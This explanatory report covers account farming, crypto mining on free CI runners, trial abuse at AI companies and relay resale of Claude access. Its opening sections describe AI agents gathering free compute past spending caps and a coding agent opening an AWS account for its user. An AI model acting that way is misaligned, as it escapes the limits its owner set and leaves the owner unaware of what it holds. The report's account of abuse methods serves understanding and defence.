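# Free cloud tiers, trial credits and promotional compute: how they are abused and how much they yield

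## What is free compute, and why does a spending limit miss it?

Free compute is computing time that a company gives away. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out processors and storage, and they let almost any newcomer use a little of both for free. Companies that host software projects or run AI models do the same. Each allowance is small, because the provider means it for one person or firm trying out the product. But someone can collect many allowances by creating many accounts under false or disposable identities, which is called account farming.

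Account farming is mostly a problem for the companies that give computing time away, but it now also concerns people who run AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, often with some money to spend. Owners commonly control an agent's resources by capping its spending. A spending cap only limits what costs money, so an agent (or a person) can obtain a good deal of free compute while the spending record stays at zero.

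### Kinds of free compute

A free tier is an ongoing allowance of a service that costs the user nothing. It usually comes with a quota, the most that one account may use in a given period. Google Cloud's free tier is typical. It covers more than 20 products up to monthly limits, has no end date, and does not roll over unused allowance. The limits apply to each billing account, which gives users a reason to open a second one.

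A trial credit is a one-off sum, valid for a limited time, that a new account can spend on a provider's services. Google Cloud gives $300 for 90 days, and Microsoft's *Build in the cloud with an Azure account* advertises $200 for 30 days. AWS gives new customers $100 for signing up and up to $100 more for completing introductory exercises. Trial credits cover more services than free tiers do, though providers exclude some expensive ones. Google Cloud doesn't let trial accounts attach GPUs, the processors that most AI work needs, and AWS's free plan excludes services that would use up the whole credit at once.

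Promotional credits are larger grants to a chosen group, such as startups, students or researchers. AWS Activate, for example, gives credits to startups, but not to accounts on AWS's free plan. Some offers fit none of these labels well, such as the practice environments AWS runs for workshops. A developer gets eight hours in one without using their own AWS account or card, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Free Sandbox Environments for Workshops* (2026).

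Programmers also get free compute through continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests code on the provider's machines whenever the code changes. Each CI job runs on a machine, usually virtual, called a runner. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives each account a monthly quota of free minutes for private projects and charges nothing for standard runners in public ones. GitHub (2025) confirmed that these runners would stay free for public projects when it announced other price changes in December 2025.

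CI is open to abuse because testing a program generally means running it, so a CI provider has to execute whatever code its customers submit. It cannot restrict them to a list of known programs, since the code is new each time. On public projects, strangers also propose changes, and the maintainers want to know whether a change breaks anything before they take the time to read it. The provider has to distinguish cryptocurrency mining from long test runs, though both keep a processor busy. Freejacking, the use of free or trial cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the provider's expense, took advantage of these difficulties.

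A notebook is a web page where the user writes code and runs it piece by piece on a remote machine. Google's Colab and similar services offer free notebooks, sometimes with a GPU, and students and data scientists use them heavily.

Free compute also includes free inference. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, and providers meter the use of language models in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. Free chatbot accounts and free allowances of calls to a model from one's own software are both free inference. Some people gather model access to resell it through a relay, a service that passes customers' requests to an AI model through a pool of accounts it controls. Machine time can partly substitute for free inference, because anyone with enough of it can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are available to download.

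### Why providers give it away

Cloud providers give away compute mostly to win customers. In RedMonk's *The New Builders*, an interview about the AWS free tier, an AWS speaker named Bowen said the tier was meant for students, entrepreneurs and aspiring developers, who should be able to learn "without worrying about incurring any cost". AWS also uses some credits to steer people toward particular services, including the one that sends alerts when spending passes a budget.

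The terms give new users a reason to start paying. When a free plan expires, AWS suspends the account and erases everything in it 90 days later unless the user upgrades. Google Cloud stops a trial user's machines and deletes them after a 30-day grace period. Someone who has spent three months building a website on either service will probably pay to keep it.

All this depends on sign-up being easy. The payments company Stripe sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in the subject, but its *Free trial abuse* describes a real dilemma for providers, which is that a trial good enough to win customers is also worth abusing. Providers can add identity checks, which tie an account to a real person or company and range from a phone code to a photo ID. Each check also slows down the honest newcomers the offer is meant for, so Stripe recommends saving the harder ones for sign-ups that already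 look risky.

### How a spending limit works

One common way to give an agent money is a virtual card, a card number without a physical card. The owner sets rules for what the card may buy. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a setup in which each agent can have its own card with its own limit, and every attempted purchase triggers a check before the charge goes through.

The check happens when the agent enters the card number and the seller sends an authorisation request through the card network to the company that runs the card. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe then confirms that the available balance covers the sum, that the card is active and that the owner's spending controls allow the purchase. If the owner has set up a server to decide on purchases, Stripe gives it two seconds to approve or decline. If the purchase is approved, Stripe holds the money until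 the seller collects it.

Owners can cap each purchase or the total over a period such as a month, but these caps are slightly inexact. Stripe warns in *Issuing spending controls* that running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, and that tips and fees can arrive later and push spending past the limit. Both problems concern how money is counted, and an owner can allow for them by setting the limit a bit low.

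No such adjustment helps with free compute, whether the limit is $50 or $5. When a service costs nothing, the seller doesn't request a payment, so Stripe has nothing to check.

Budgets on the cloud provider's side have the same gap. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argued that services which bill by usage should by default cut customers off at a fixed sum, because a warning email does not stop a runaway program while its owner sleeps. Google Cloud had launched such caps in July 2026, and AWS followed in September. A hard cap is better than an email, but these caps limit spending in dollars and apply within a project, so they do not cover an account that the agent opens elsewhere. According to AWS, its spend limit comes with the paid plan, so users cannot set one on the free plan.

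### The arithmetic

A short formula captures the problem. For a single service,

R = S/p + F

where R is the amount of computing obtained, S is the money spent, p is the price of one unit and F is the amount that comes free. If the owner caps spending at B dollars, the most the agent can obtain is B/p + F. The cap shrinks the first term. It does nothing to F, and an owner who sets B to zero still leaves the agent with all of F.

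Suppose an agent has a card with a $50 limit and spends it on CI minutes on GitHub. A standard two-core Linux runner costs $0.006 a minute, so the card buys about 8,333 minutes. A free account also includes 2,000 minutes a month for private projects, and GitHub bills only for usage beyond that. The agent therefore gets about 10,333 minutes, while its owner's card statement shows $50. The free minutes are worth $12 at list price, an amount few owners would worry about.

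Suppose the agent controls n accounts, each with the same allowance. The maximum becomes B/p + nF. With five accounts, the free part is 10,000 minutes, which is more than the card can buy, and an agent that used only those minutes would have a card statement of $0. The free part is therefore limited by how many accounts the agent can open and keep. The limit is looser still for public projects, because GitHub sets no monthly quota of minutes for standard runners there.

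In the same formula, a trial credit of C dollars adds C/p units of computing to F. At the same prices, one $300 Google Cloud trial buys six times as much as the $50 card, as long as the credit covers what the agent wants.

When an agent uses several services, each has its own S, p and F, and the owner's cap applies to the total spent across them. The formula also ignores differences between units of compute. Ten thousand minutes on small separate machines are fine for running tests but close to useless for training a large AI model, which needs many GPUs working together. R is therefore best read as a count of the units the agent holds, and how much the agent can do with them is harder to determine.

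### When there is a card on file

Many trials ask for a card but don't charge it. Google Cloud requires a payment method and says it uses the details to verify identity and reduce fraud. It then places a temporary hold of $0 to $1 on the card. Microsoft may place a $1 hold for an Azure account and reverses it after verification.

So the card company does register something, but how much depends on the size of the hold. A $1 hold is an ordinary small authorisation, so it counts towards the limit until the seller releases it, and the sign-up would fail if the owner had barred the card from that category of seller. Stripe classes a hold of zero as a card verification, approves it by default if it passes basic security checks, and shows it to the business running the card programme only if that business has asked to see such verifications. An owner could therefore easily miss the sign-up as well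 as everything after it.

In both cases the card record stops at the sign-up, because the $300 of computing that follows is never charged to the card. The provider does record it. A sample Google Cloud billing report lists $33.75 of processor time at the normal rate, a saving of $33.75, and a subtotal of $0.00. Anyone with access to the billing account can see what the computing would have cost at the normal rate. If the agent opened the account itself, though, the agent's owner may not know the report exists.

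Even this trace on the card is becoming less common. AWS now tells most new customers that they need no payment method, though it may still ask for one to verify identity. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes an AWS developer advocate's post about a coding agent that opened such an account for its user, with the $100 credit and no card. Ganglani worried about who had approved the agent's authority to spend. For an owner who relies on a card limit, the free phase is the bigger problem, because there is no hold for the limit to act on.

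The limit applies again when a trial becomes a paid plan. The large clouds mostly wait for the user to make that change. Google Cloud bills nothing until the user upgrades manually, and Microsoft requires Azure users to remove a built-in spending limit before they can use more than the credit. An account on the AWS free plan stops, but on the paid plan AWS automatically charges for whatever the credit does not cover. Many software subscriptions start charging the card when the trial ends. Once paid billing starts, the usage belongs to S, and the card company tests each charge as usual.

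### Free, stolen and unpaid

In this report, compute is free when the provider has set its price to zero for the account using it, even if the user isn't entitled to it. AWS allows its free credits on only one account per customer, and Google Cloud offers its trial only to people who have never had one. An account farmer, who opens many accounts to collect such offers, breaks these terms but is never billed, so a spending limit misses the compute.

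Stolen compute is billed at full price, but to the victim. A thief obtains a customer's password or access key and runs machines on that customer's account. This can be confused with account farming because the machines may do the same work, such as mining. However, a budget on the victim's account can catch the theft, since the victim's spending goes up. Computing bought with a stolen card number is also paid for rather than free. Stripe's *Free trial abuse*, a second guide with that title, treats this as a separate fraud that often comes later, after the abuser has used trial accounts to learn how a company's sign-up works.

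Compute can also be billed but never paid for. A prepaid or nearly empty card can pass the check at sign-up and then fail when billing begins. Stripe counts this as a form of trial abuse, which is reasonable from the seller's point of view. For an agent's owner, the problem is debt, and a card limit can contribute to it. A provider that bills at the end of the month may have supplied $500 of computing by the time it first tries to charge a card with a $50 limit. The card company declines the charge, as the owner asked, but the agent has already used the computing and the owner may still owe $500.

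## How was free computing time turned into cryptocurrency?

Cryptocurrency mining gave account farmers a way to turn small, scattered allowances into money. Many cryptocurrencies use proof of work, in which the network awards new coins to computers for solving a numerical puzzle. A miner's computer guesses at the answer, nearly always wrongly, and its chance of a reward depends on how many guesses it makes compared with everyone else. Because each guess is independent, a thousand weak machines that never communicate can earn as much as one machine a thousand times as fast. Mining therefore suits free accounts, where each machine is small and may be gone within hours.

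Most small miners join a mining pool, a group that shares its rewards in proportion to each member's work, so even an hour on one machine earns a fraction of a coin. The pool pays into a wallet address, which works like a bank account number but carries no name. Mining takes processor time but hardly any data, and a miner needs no customers. Specialised chips do nearly all Bitcoin mining, and an ordinary processor earns practically nothing from it. Monero, a smaller currency, uses a puzzle that suits ordinary processors, which most free accounts provide.

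### The 2014 demonstration

In 2014, Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar of the security firm Bishop Fox tried this openly, to find out whether they could build a botnet out of free cloud services. A botnet is a network of computers under one person's control, which criminals usually assemble by infecting strangers' machines. Ragan and Salazar instead wrote software that registered for free tiers and trials and managed the resulting accounts as a single group. They showed it at the RSA security conference in February, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014), and at Black Hat, another security conference, in August.

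Peters (2014) reported in *CloudBot* that two researchers had opened 1,000 accounts at roughly 150 services. The providers were small companies, startups and some resellers of capacity from bigger clouds. The researchers used a cheap laptop, a browser and an internet connection, and paid nothing for the accounts. About two-thirds of the services they examined checked only that a new user's email address worked.

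The researchers mined Litecoin, because Bitcoin was already hard to mine without graphics processors. Press reports put the proceeds at $1,750 a week. LinuxSecurity's *LiteCoin Botnet* attributes 25 cents a day to each of 150 services, which would come to only $262.50 a week. The same rate from each of 1,000 accounts comes to exactly $1,750, so it was almost certainly per account. The $1,750 also seems to be what the machines could have earned, not what they did earn, since Softpedia's *Cloud Botnets Used for Mining Crypto Currency* reported that they "had the power to generate" as much as that. The slides for the talk, Bishop Fox's *CloudBots* (2014), list eleven machines under heavy load after the mining software started, so the researchers did mine, but there is no good reason to think they earned $1,750 every week.

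Others had probably had the same idea. Before Ragan and Salazar could try their software on some sites, the providers had "temporarily disabled" their free trials, and one provider blamed suspected abuse by criminal hackers. The pair also pointed out that a trial's expiry was not much of an obstacle, because the date was predictable and the software could have registered a replacement by then. They had wanted to find out whether such abuse would keep rising, and Ragan told Peters that the answer was "undoubtedly yes".

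### The wave of 2020 and 2021

Mining on free accounts increased when coin prices rose. The total value of mineable cryptocurrencies grew from about $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, according to LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI*. The same free account could then earn several times as much for the same work. LayerCI sold continuous integration (CI) services and had miners on its own machines, so it had a grievance, but its explanation fits what others saw. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* describes gangs that switched from breaking into badly maintained servers to signing up for free tiers, and that registered again when an allowance ran out.

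CI services attracted many of these miners because they run whatever code a customer submits. Aqua Security, which sells protection for cloud software, caught an early campaign within hours of its launch. The campaign used 11 GitHub users with 51 projects between them, and 56 accounts on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. The projects and accounts used the names of well-known programs. Each change to a project triggered automatic builds at several companies, every build ran a Monero miner, and the jobs kept making further changes. In three days the campaign produced about 23,300 changes on GitHub and 5,800 builds on Docker Hub, which Aqua Security counted as roughly 30,000 mining sessions. ITPro's *Monero miners target cloud-native development environments* dates this to September, most likely of 2020. It also reports that in a second round, attackers set up 92 Docker Hub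 registries and 92 projects on Bitbucket, another code host, within four days.

Other miners worked on a much smaller scale. LayerCI found a GitHub user whose single project recorded a change every hour, 717 in one month. Each change started mining jobs at four CI companies. At the peak price of WebDollar, an obscure coin, this earned about $77 a month. Another user, apparently in Vietnam, was making $2.50 a month from each miner on a CI service called Shippable. LayerCI estimated that 60 of these miners running at once, earning $150 a month, would match a full-time wage there.

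In the autumn of 2020, some miners began putting mining jobs into pull requests, which are proposals to change somebody else's project. If a project tested pull requests automatically, GitHub ran the jobs whether or not the maintainer approved the change. In The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto-mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure*, Justin Perdok, a Dutch security engineer whose projects miners had used this way, said he had seen a single attack start up to 100 miners and had found an account that filed hundreds of such requests. The attacks did not appear to harm the maintainers' code, but they ran on GitHub's computers. The attackers registered new accounts as fast as GitHub suspended them.

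The pull requests that drew news coverage were not the miners' main route into GitHub, according to Nat Friedman, its chief executive at the time. In remarks that TechBeacon reprinted, Friedman said that every provider of free compute was under some level of attack, and that without countermeasures "the miners will consume all available CPU". He had a reason to play down a weakness in GitHub's own product, but Drew DeVault of SourceHut, a smaller code host, gave much the same account of the wider problem. Willison (2021) quotes DeVault describing informal working groups in which competing companies shared defences, and thousands of hours of engineers' time spent on the problem. GitHub (2021) acknowledged that abuse had slowed its CI service and at times made it unavailable to open-source projects.

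Docker (2021), the company behind Docker Hub, reported that its build hours rose to twice the usual load in April 2021 and that it had deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of the month. If mining explains the whole increase, miners were using as much build time as all of Docker's genuine users combined. Despite the bans, about 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. In June, Docker ended automated builds on its free plan. GitLab and Travis CI, two other CI providers, had restricted their free offers the previous autumn.

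### Following the wallet addresses

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that were either explaining an unpopular change or selling security products. Li, Liu and colleagues looked for the miners directly in *Robbery on DevOps* (2022), a study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. "DevOps" is the industry's word for the practices around building and running software, including CI.

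The researchers searched GitHub projects and the logs of CI platforms for wallet addresses and the internet addresses of mining pools. To be paid, a miner must specify where the coins should go, and ordinary software has little reason to contain either kind of address. Measuring processor use would have produced many false alarms, because mining looks so much like a long test run.

The researchers found 1,974 cases of mining, which they grouped into 30 campaigns involving 12 cryptocurrencies. They traced the cases to 607 GitHub accounts, 865 GitHub projects and 104 wallet addresses. Li and colleagues count 11 "mainstream" platforms in their abstract but 23 in a graphic on their conference poster. The larger number may include minor services. The mining on free CI ran from 2014, the year Ragan and Salazar gave their talk, to 2021. The longest mining job lasted 33 months.

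Li and colleagues put the miners' revenue at more than $20,000 a month, with Monero bringing in the most. Split evenly among 30 campaigns, that would be about $670 a month each, though the real distribution was probably lopsided. Coin prices changed so much over those seven years that the total is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The case count is likely too low, because the method detects a miner only if an address appears in public code or a surviving log. It would miss people who worked in private projects, deleted their traces, or kept the wallet address off the CI platform.

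Mining on GitHub continued after the study's period ended. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro found more than 1,000 projects that used GitHub's free runners to mine. Not all the miners were experts. Trend Micro's *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* describes one user who put copies of the same settings file in several places, apparently unsure where it belonged, and another who asked for 60 simultaneous jobs while setting a maximum of 50. Several accounts paid into the same wallets, so there were fewer miners than usernames. Earnings could be small. Aqua Security's *The New Octocat Coin*, also from 2022, describes a miner whose machines had earned a reward of 287 coins of the cryptocurrency Verus, worth about $200.

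### PURPLEURCHIN

In October 2022, the security company Sysdig described the largest operation on record, which it named PURPLEURCHIN. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reports that Sysdig's scanning software flagged one suspicious package on Docker Hub, and that the researchers then found more than 130 related ones. Together the packages formed a system that created accounts, started mining jobs on them, and gave the operator a dashboard showing how many miners were running and what the wallets contained.

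A single run of a GitHub job could launch more than 30 miners. They connected to a server the operator controlled, which passed their work to the mining pools and hid the wallet addresses. Li and colleagues' search depended on finding wallet addresses, so it could easily have missed an operation like this.

At the three main providers, Sysdig found more than 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku, which hosts web applications, and 900 on Buddy, a CI service. Some outlets gave a different number for GitHub, such as the 300 in SoS-VO's *Massive Cryptomining Campaign Abuses Free-Tier Cloud Dev Resources*. The lower figure is right. Morin writes "more than 30" and lists 42 GitHub usernames at the end, and Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking* also has "more than 30". Somebody probably added a zero, and others copied it.

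Sysdig was puzzled that PURPLEURCHIN mined Tidecoin, Yenten, Sugarchain and other little-known currencies, because the profits looked minimal even at scale. Morin suggests that the operator might have been practising before moving on to Monero or Bitcoin, or hoping to gain a majority of the computing power behind a small currency, which would allow fraud against everyone who held it. The mining might also have been a decoy for something worse. Sysdig had no direct evidence for any of these explanations. Another possibility Morin mentions is that the mining software for these coins was harder for providers to detect.

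Three months later, Unit 42 published a much bigger count. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which also sells cloud security. It attributed the campaign to a group based in South Africa that it calls Automated Libra, and analysed more than 250 gigabytes of the group's data. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. The researchers also found more than 40 wallets, and software that automatically traded the coins on several exchanges. The automated trading makes it more likely that the group mined for profit than as a decoy or to attack a currency.

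Sysdig's and Unit 42's counts are compatible. Sysdig counted the accounts its researchers could find in autumn 2022, while Unit 42 used the group's own records, which went back much further. Unit 42 traced the group's activity to August 2019, although elsewhere it puts the start in early 2020 with medium confidence. Its figure of 130,000 is therefore a running total of accounts created, many of which must have stopped working before anyone counted them. Unit 42 did not measure how well the whole system worked.

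At its peak, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute, or 4,320 to 7,200 a day if it never stopped. Subtracting the Heroku accounts from Unit 42's total leaves roughly 29,000, which the group would have created within a week at that rate. Either it worked at that rate only in short bursts, or Unit 42 saw only some of the accounts. Unit 42 did warn that its GitHub count was incomplete.

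The peak came in November 2022, the month after Sysdig published details of the scheme, the names of the services and a list of accounts. The group's GitHub sign-ups rose sharply compared with September and October. Exposure evidently did not stop the operators, and they may have hurried to use what they had built while it still worked.

### "Play and Run"

Unit 42 also found that some of the group's accounts owed money. In a tactic Unit 42 calls "Play and Run", the user uses computing that the provider will bill for later, then abandons the account when the bill arrives. Unit 42 believes the group opened some accounts with false details and fake or stolen card numbers.

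This is unpaid compute rather than free compute, and its extent is harder to estimate. One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190. It suspects that others were much larger, given the size of the operation, but this is a guess. At one point, Unit 42 implies that every GitHub account left a bill, while its summary mentions unpaid balances on "several" of the accounts across some platforms. The summary is probably more accurate, because a GitHub account that stays within its free minutes owes nothing, and there is far more evidence of free use than of debt.

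The two tactics are easy to combine. Someone who has automated opening accounts loses nothing when a provider closes one over an unpaid bill, so they have no reason to stop when the free allowance runs out if the provider keeps the machines running.

### What the miner gained and the provider lost

Sysdig's researchers estimated that each free account costs GitHub $15 a month and the other providers $7 to $10. They also estimated that a miner would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137. The same computing would cost about $103,000 on GitHub's cheapest Linux runner. According to Morin, a provider would lose more than $100,000 for each Monero the miner gained.

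By this estimate, the miner collected $137 from $103,000 of GitHub's computing, or roughly 13 cents for every $100. At $15 per account for a month, $103,000 corresponds to nearly 6,900 accounts, each earning about two cents.

The $103,000 estimate values GitHub's minutes at $15 per 2,000, or three-quarters of a cent each, which is about what GitHub charges customers. GitHub's own costs for electricity and hardware must be lower. If they were only a tenth of the list price, GitHub would still have lost about $10,300 for the miner's $137, or $75 for every dollar the miner gained. But the estimate leaves out the engineers' time that Friedman and DeVault complained about and the slower service for paying customers.

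The gap is so wide because miners compete for a roughly fixed supply of new coins, which the network divides according to the work each one does. As long as mining is profitable, more people join and everyone's share shrinks, until a unit of work earns little more than it costs the most efficient miners. Those miners own their machines and look for the cheapest electricity. A customer who rents a runner by the minute also pays for convenience, support and the provider's profit, none of which earns extra coins. By Sysdig's figures, Monero would have had to sell for more than $100,000 a coin for mining on rented GitHub runners to break even.

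For a miner with n accounts, the monthly profit is

profit = n × (v − c − a)

where v is the value of the coins that one account produces, c is what the miner pays for its computing, and a is the monthly cost of opening and maintaining the account. A customer paying list price would have v at $0.02 and c at $15, and would lose almost the whole $15. On a free account c is zero, so mining is profitable whenever a is smaller than v. That is a demanding condition when v is two cents. Nobody could fill in sign-up forms by hand for that money, which is probably why so much of PURPLEURCHIN's software dealt with creating accounts. It also means that a sign-up check can defeat this sort of mining by adding just a few cents to the cost of each account.

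Other estimates of v are a good deal higher:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| LinuxSecurity, 2014 | One free account mining Litecoin all day | about $7.50 |
| LayerCI, 2021 | One project with jobs at four CI companies | $77 |
| LayerCI, 2021 | One Monero miner on Shippable | $2.50 |
| Li and colleagues, 2014–2021 | Average over 1,974 cases | about $10 |
| Morin, 2022 | One GitHub account with 2,000 free minutes | about $0.02 |

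Much of the spread comes from running time. GitHub's 2,000 minutes are about 33 hours, whereas a miner that never stops runs for about 730 hours a month. Per hour, the Shippable miner earned about a third of a cent and Sysdig's hypothetical GitHub account about 0.06 cents. Higher coin prices in the spring of 2021 probably explain much of the remaining difference. The average for Li and colleagues' cases is especially rough, because it assumes they were all active in the same month. Even the Shippable rate is about a hundredth of the 36 cents an hour that GitHub now charges for a standard Linux runner. The boom made free mining more attractive, but paying for such machines would still have cost far more than the mining earned.

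The low figure for GitHub makes it unclear whether PURPLEURCHIN was worth the effort. The accounts that Sysdig found would have cost their providers about $21,000 to $30,000 a month if all of them were active at once. If providers lost $750 for every dollar mined, the operator would have earned about $28 to $40 a month. Morin concludes that mining can be profitable for someone with thousands of accounts, but Sysdig's own estimate is that several thousand bring in $137. If each of the 130,000 accounts Unit 42 reported earned two cents, the total would be $2,600, which is not much for three years of fairly skilled work.

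The group probably did better than that. Heroku accounts may have run longer than GitHub's 33 hours, and an account could last more than one month. An obscure coin also has fewer miners to share its rewards, although it is harder to sell. Still, neither Sysdig's nor Unit 42's figures point to large profits. Most of the value the providers lost went to nobody, because it was used up on guesses that a specialist miner could have made for a tiny fraction of the price.

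LayerCI argued in 2021 that free tiers would be safe in the long run only if cryptocurrencies gave up proof of work, as Ethereum, the second largest, was planning to do. Ethereum did so in September 2022, but PURPLEURCHIN peaked two months later, mining other coins. LayerCI was right about the incentive, but removing it would have required every currency that an ordinary processor can mine to follow Ethereum, and Monero and many smaller ones did not.

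### Mining in 2025

People were still mining on other people's machines in 2025. SecurityWeek reported that year that attackers were looking for business systems with careless security settings. The security company Wiz found the attackers using one cluster of several hundred machines whose processors and memory would have cost "tens of thousands of dollars per month" to rent. In November, The Hacker News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (2025) described a campaign in which attackers mined on Nvidia GPU clusters they had taken over through Ray, an open-source framework for running AI programs on many machines.

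Both cases involve stolen compute. It is less clear how much mining still happens on free accounts. The incentive remains, since a coin mined on someone else's processor is nearly all profit, but a miner able to break into a company's cluster has little reason to prefer free accounts. One such cluster offers hundreds of machines with no monthly quota or sign-up forms, while a free GitHub account offers 33 hours a month on a two-core machine.

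## How did the abuse move from mining to AI models?

Sysdig estimated that a miner made only about 13 cents from every $100 of GitHub's machine time. Free access to an AI model keeps much more of its value because the recipient can use the output or sell the access to someone who would otherwise pay the provider. The resellers that investigators examined in 2026 charged roughly 2% to 15% of the official price, so $100 of free model use could bring in $2 to $15.

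The gap comes from competition. Specialist miners undercut anyone who mines on rented machines, but nobody can undercut Anthropic in the same way on its Claude models, because it keeps their parameters private. Buyers therefore compare a reseller's price with Anthropic's. They could switch to an open-weight model, but many want Claude in particular.

An abuser can also keep the output without selling anything. In Stripe's April 2026 conference talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, Jacob Witt, a product manager at the AI coding tool Cursor, described one such case. Cursor did not charge for requests that ended in an error, and it counted cancelled requests as errors. Some users let the agent write nearly all of their code, cancelled at the last moment and kept the work. The losses were small when a request ran for ten seconds and cost two or three cents, but they became serious once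 agents worked for half an hour and a single request could cost $100. When Cursor closed the loophole, complaints on its forum were so convincing that the company nearly reversed the change before concluding that bots had posted them.

Free accounts for ordinary software never attracted this much interest from thieves. In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*, Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, says such accounts cost the provider little and give a thief little to sell. Every request to an AI model costs money to answer, and many AI products run on another company's model, so abuse adds to the bill they pay that company. Sands describes one large AI company that spent $25 on model use for each free trial. Only 4% of the trials led to a paid subscription, so the company spent $625 for each paying customer. Sands says most of the people on those trials never meant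 to pay.

Mining did have one advantage, since a miner needs no customers. Someone who wants to sell access to a thousand free model accounts has to find buyers, keep the service running and replace accounts as providers close them. None of the investigations traces particular miners into this business, so it is unclear whether the same people switched.

### How many sign-ups are abusive?

Stripe has published the most figures on this. Many AI companies take payments through it, and some also send it details of each sign-up so that its fraud tool, Radar, can assess the risk before a new user gets any credit. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch, May 2026) reported that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network had links to multi-account abuse. Bakouch defines this as one person creating several accounts to reuse promotions, or to spread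 out the use of stolen cards and delay detection. The figure therefore includes some fraud unrelated to free compute.

Sources also define Stripe's "one in six" figure in other ways. Stripe's *Stop abuse across the customer lifecycle* applies it to registrations by "bad actors already known to Stripe", which would include a card thief opening a first account at an AI company. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports it as a share of attempted sign-ups, some of which Radar presumably stopped. In *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc*, Roberts (2026) reports that Collison went further and attributed one in six new sign-ups to token thieves. The safest reading is that Stripe's software linked about a sixth of attempted registrations to someone Stripe had reason to suspect.

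The sixth of sign-ups that are abusive also come from far less than a sixth of people. Stripe reports that one user opened more than 86,000 accounts at a single AI company and never made a legitimate payment. A handful of such users could account for most of the abusive sign-ups at a small firm. The share across all AI companies may be lower, because Stripe sells the tool that produces these counts and the companies most likely to screen their sign-ups are those that already have an abuse problem.

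The share seems to have risen quickly. An earlier Stripe analysis, summarised by Plushcap (2026), put it at 7.4% from November 2025 to February 2026. The figure was 14% in the April talk and above 16% by May. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Stripe was improving Radar's sign-up screening over the same months.

Stripe's figures for the growth of free trial abuse are hard to reconcile. Lin and Wang reported in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In May, Sands told Roberts that such abuse had "more than doubled" over six months. Both could be true, but few people would describe a sixfold increase that way. Stripe may have measured different groups of companies for each figure.

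Lin and Wang report that Radar blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months and prevented an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs, or about $8 per trial. Stripe detects 155,000 fraudulent trials a day across its network. If all of them went through at AI companies and cost $8 each, the losses would be about $1.2 million a day, or $450 million a year. The true figure must be lower, because some of those trials were for other kinds of software and Radar blocked many of them.

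If each account provided the same $8 of computing, the user with 86,000 accounts could have taken about $690,000 worth. Reselling it at a tenth of its price would bring in about $69,000.

Okta, which sells sign-in software, saw the same pattern at an AI video company that offers free trials. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* counts more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. It says the period began in June 2023, but this looks like a typo for June 2026, because Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says the attempts took place within one month of 2026. That would be about 3,500 a day. Okta does not say how many succeeded.

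Sands told Roberts that abusers run agents that use up a trial's tokens within minutes, before staff can look into the account. According to Lin and Wang, AI startups that let anyone start a trial and connect their own software to the model see ten times as many abuse attempts as AI companies that sell to large businesses. That fits with abusers reselling access, since a reseller needs a connection that software can use.

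### State-linked and criminal groups

Some of the people who gather free model access are hackers who want it for their own work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that state-linked and criminal groups are trying to get large amounts of anonymous access to premium models, and that they subsidise their operations by abusing trials and steadily cycling through accounts.

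Google's two detailed examples both involve groups with links to China. One tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium accounts in bulk and immediately cancels them. The other, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models and share the cost. These examples are decent evidence that such groups want free access, but weaker evidence of how much they get, because Google describes the first case only as attempted use, and cost sharing in the second implies that somebody paid for at least some of the accounts.

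The same publication reports that a hacking group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google does not say that APT45 used farmed accounts, but a group working at this volume would soon reach the limits of one free account, and it would have good reasons not to put its own name on a paid one.

### From account farmer to buyer

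Most of the resale business that investigators have described serves customers in China. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, and its restrictions have created demand for relays. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian describes a resale chain in which most participants handle only one or two links and never meet the other participants.

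The chain starts with account farmers, who register accounts in bulk or buy them. Other specialists supply them with foreign phone numbers, payment cards and, since some providers began asking for photo ID, people willing to be verified. The farmers then sell the accounts to relay operators.

The customer's software sends its request to the relay instead of to Anthropic. The relay picks an account from its pool, forwards the request through it, and passes the answer back. Anthropic sees the relay's account and internet address but not the customer's. When Anthropic closes an account, the relay operator adds another. The software is mostly open source, and Willison (2026) points out in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that it has legitimate uses, because ordinary companies also spread requests over several accounts.

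The buyers are professors, students, hobbyists, software companies and smaller resellers. In China they usually pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and they don't need a foreign card or a way around the country's internet controls. If Anthropic shuts down a relay, another can replace it, because the farmers still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude.

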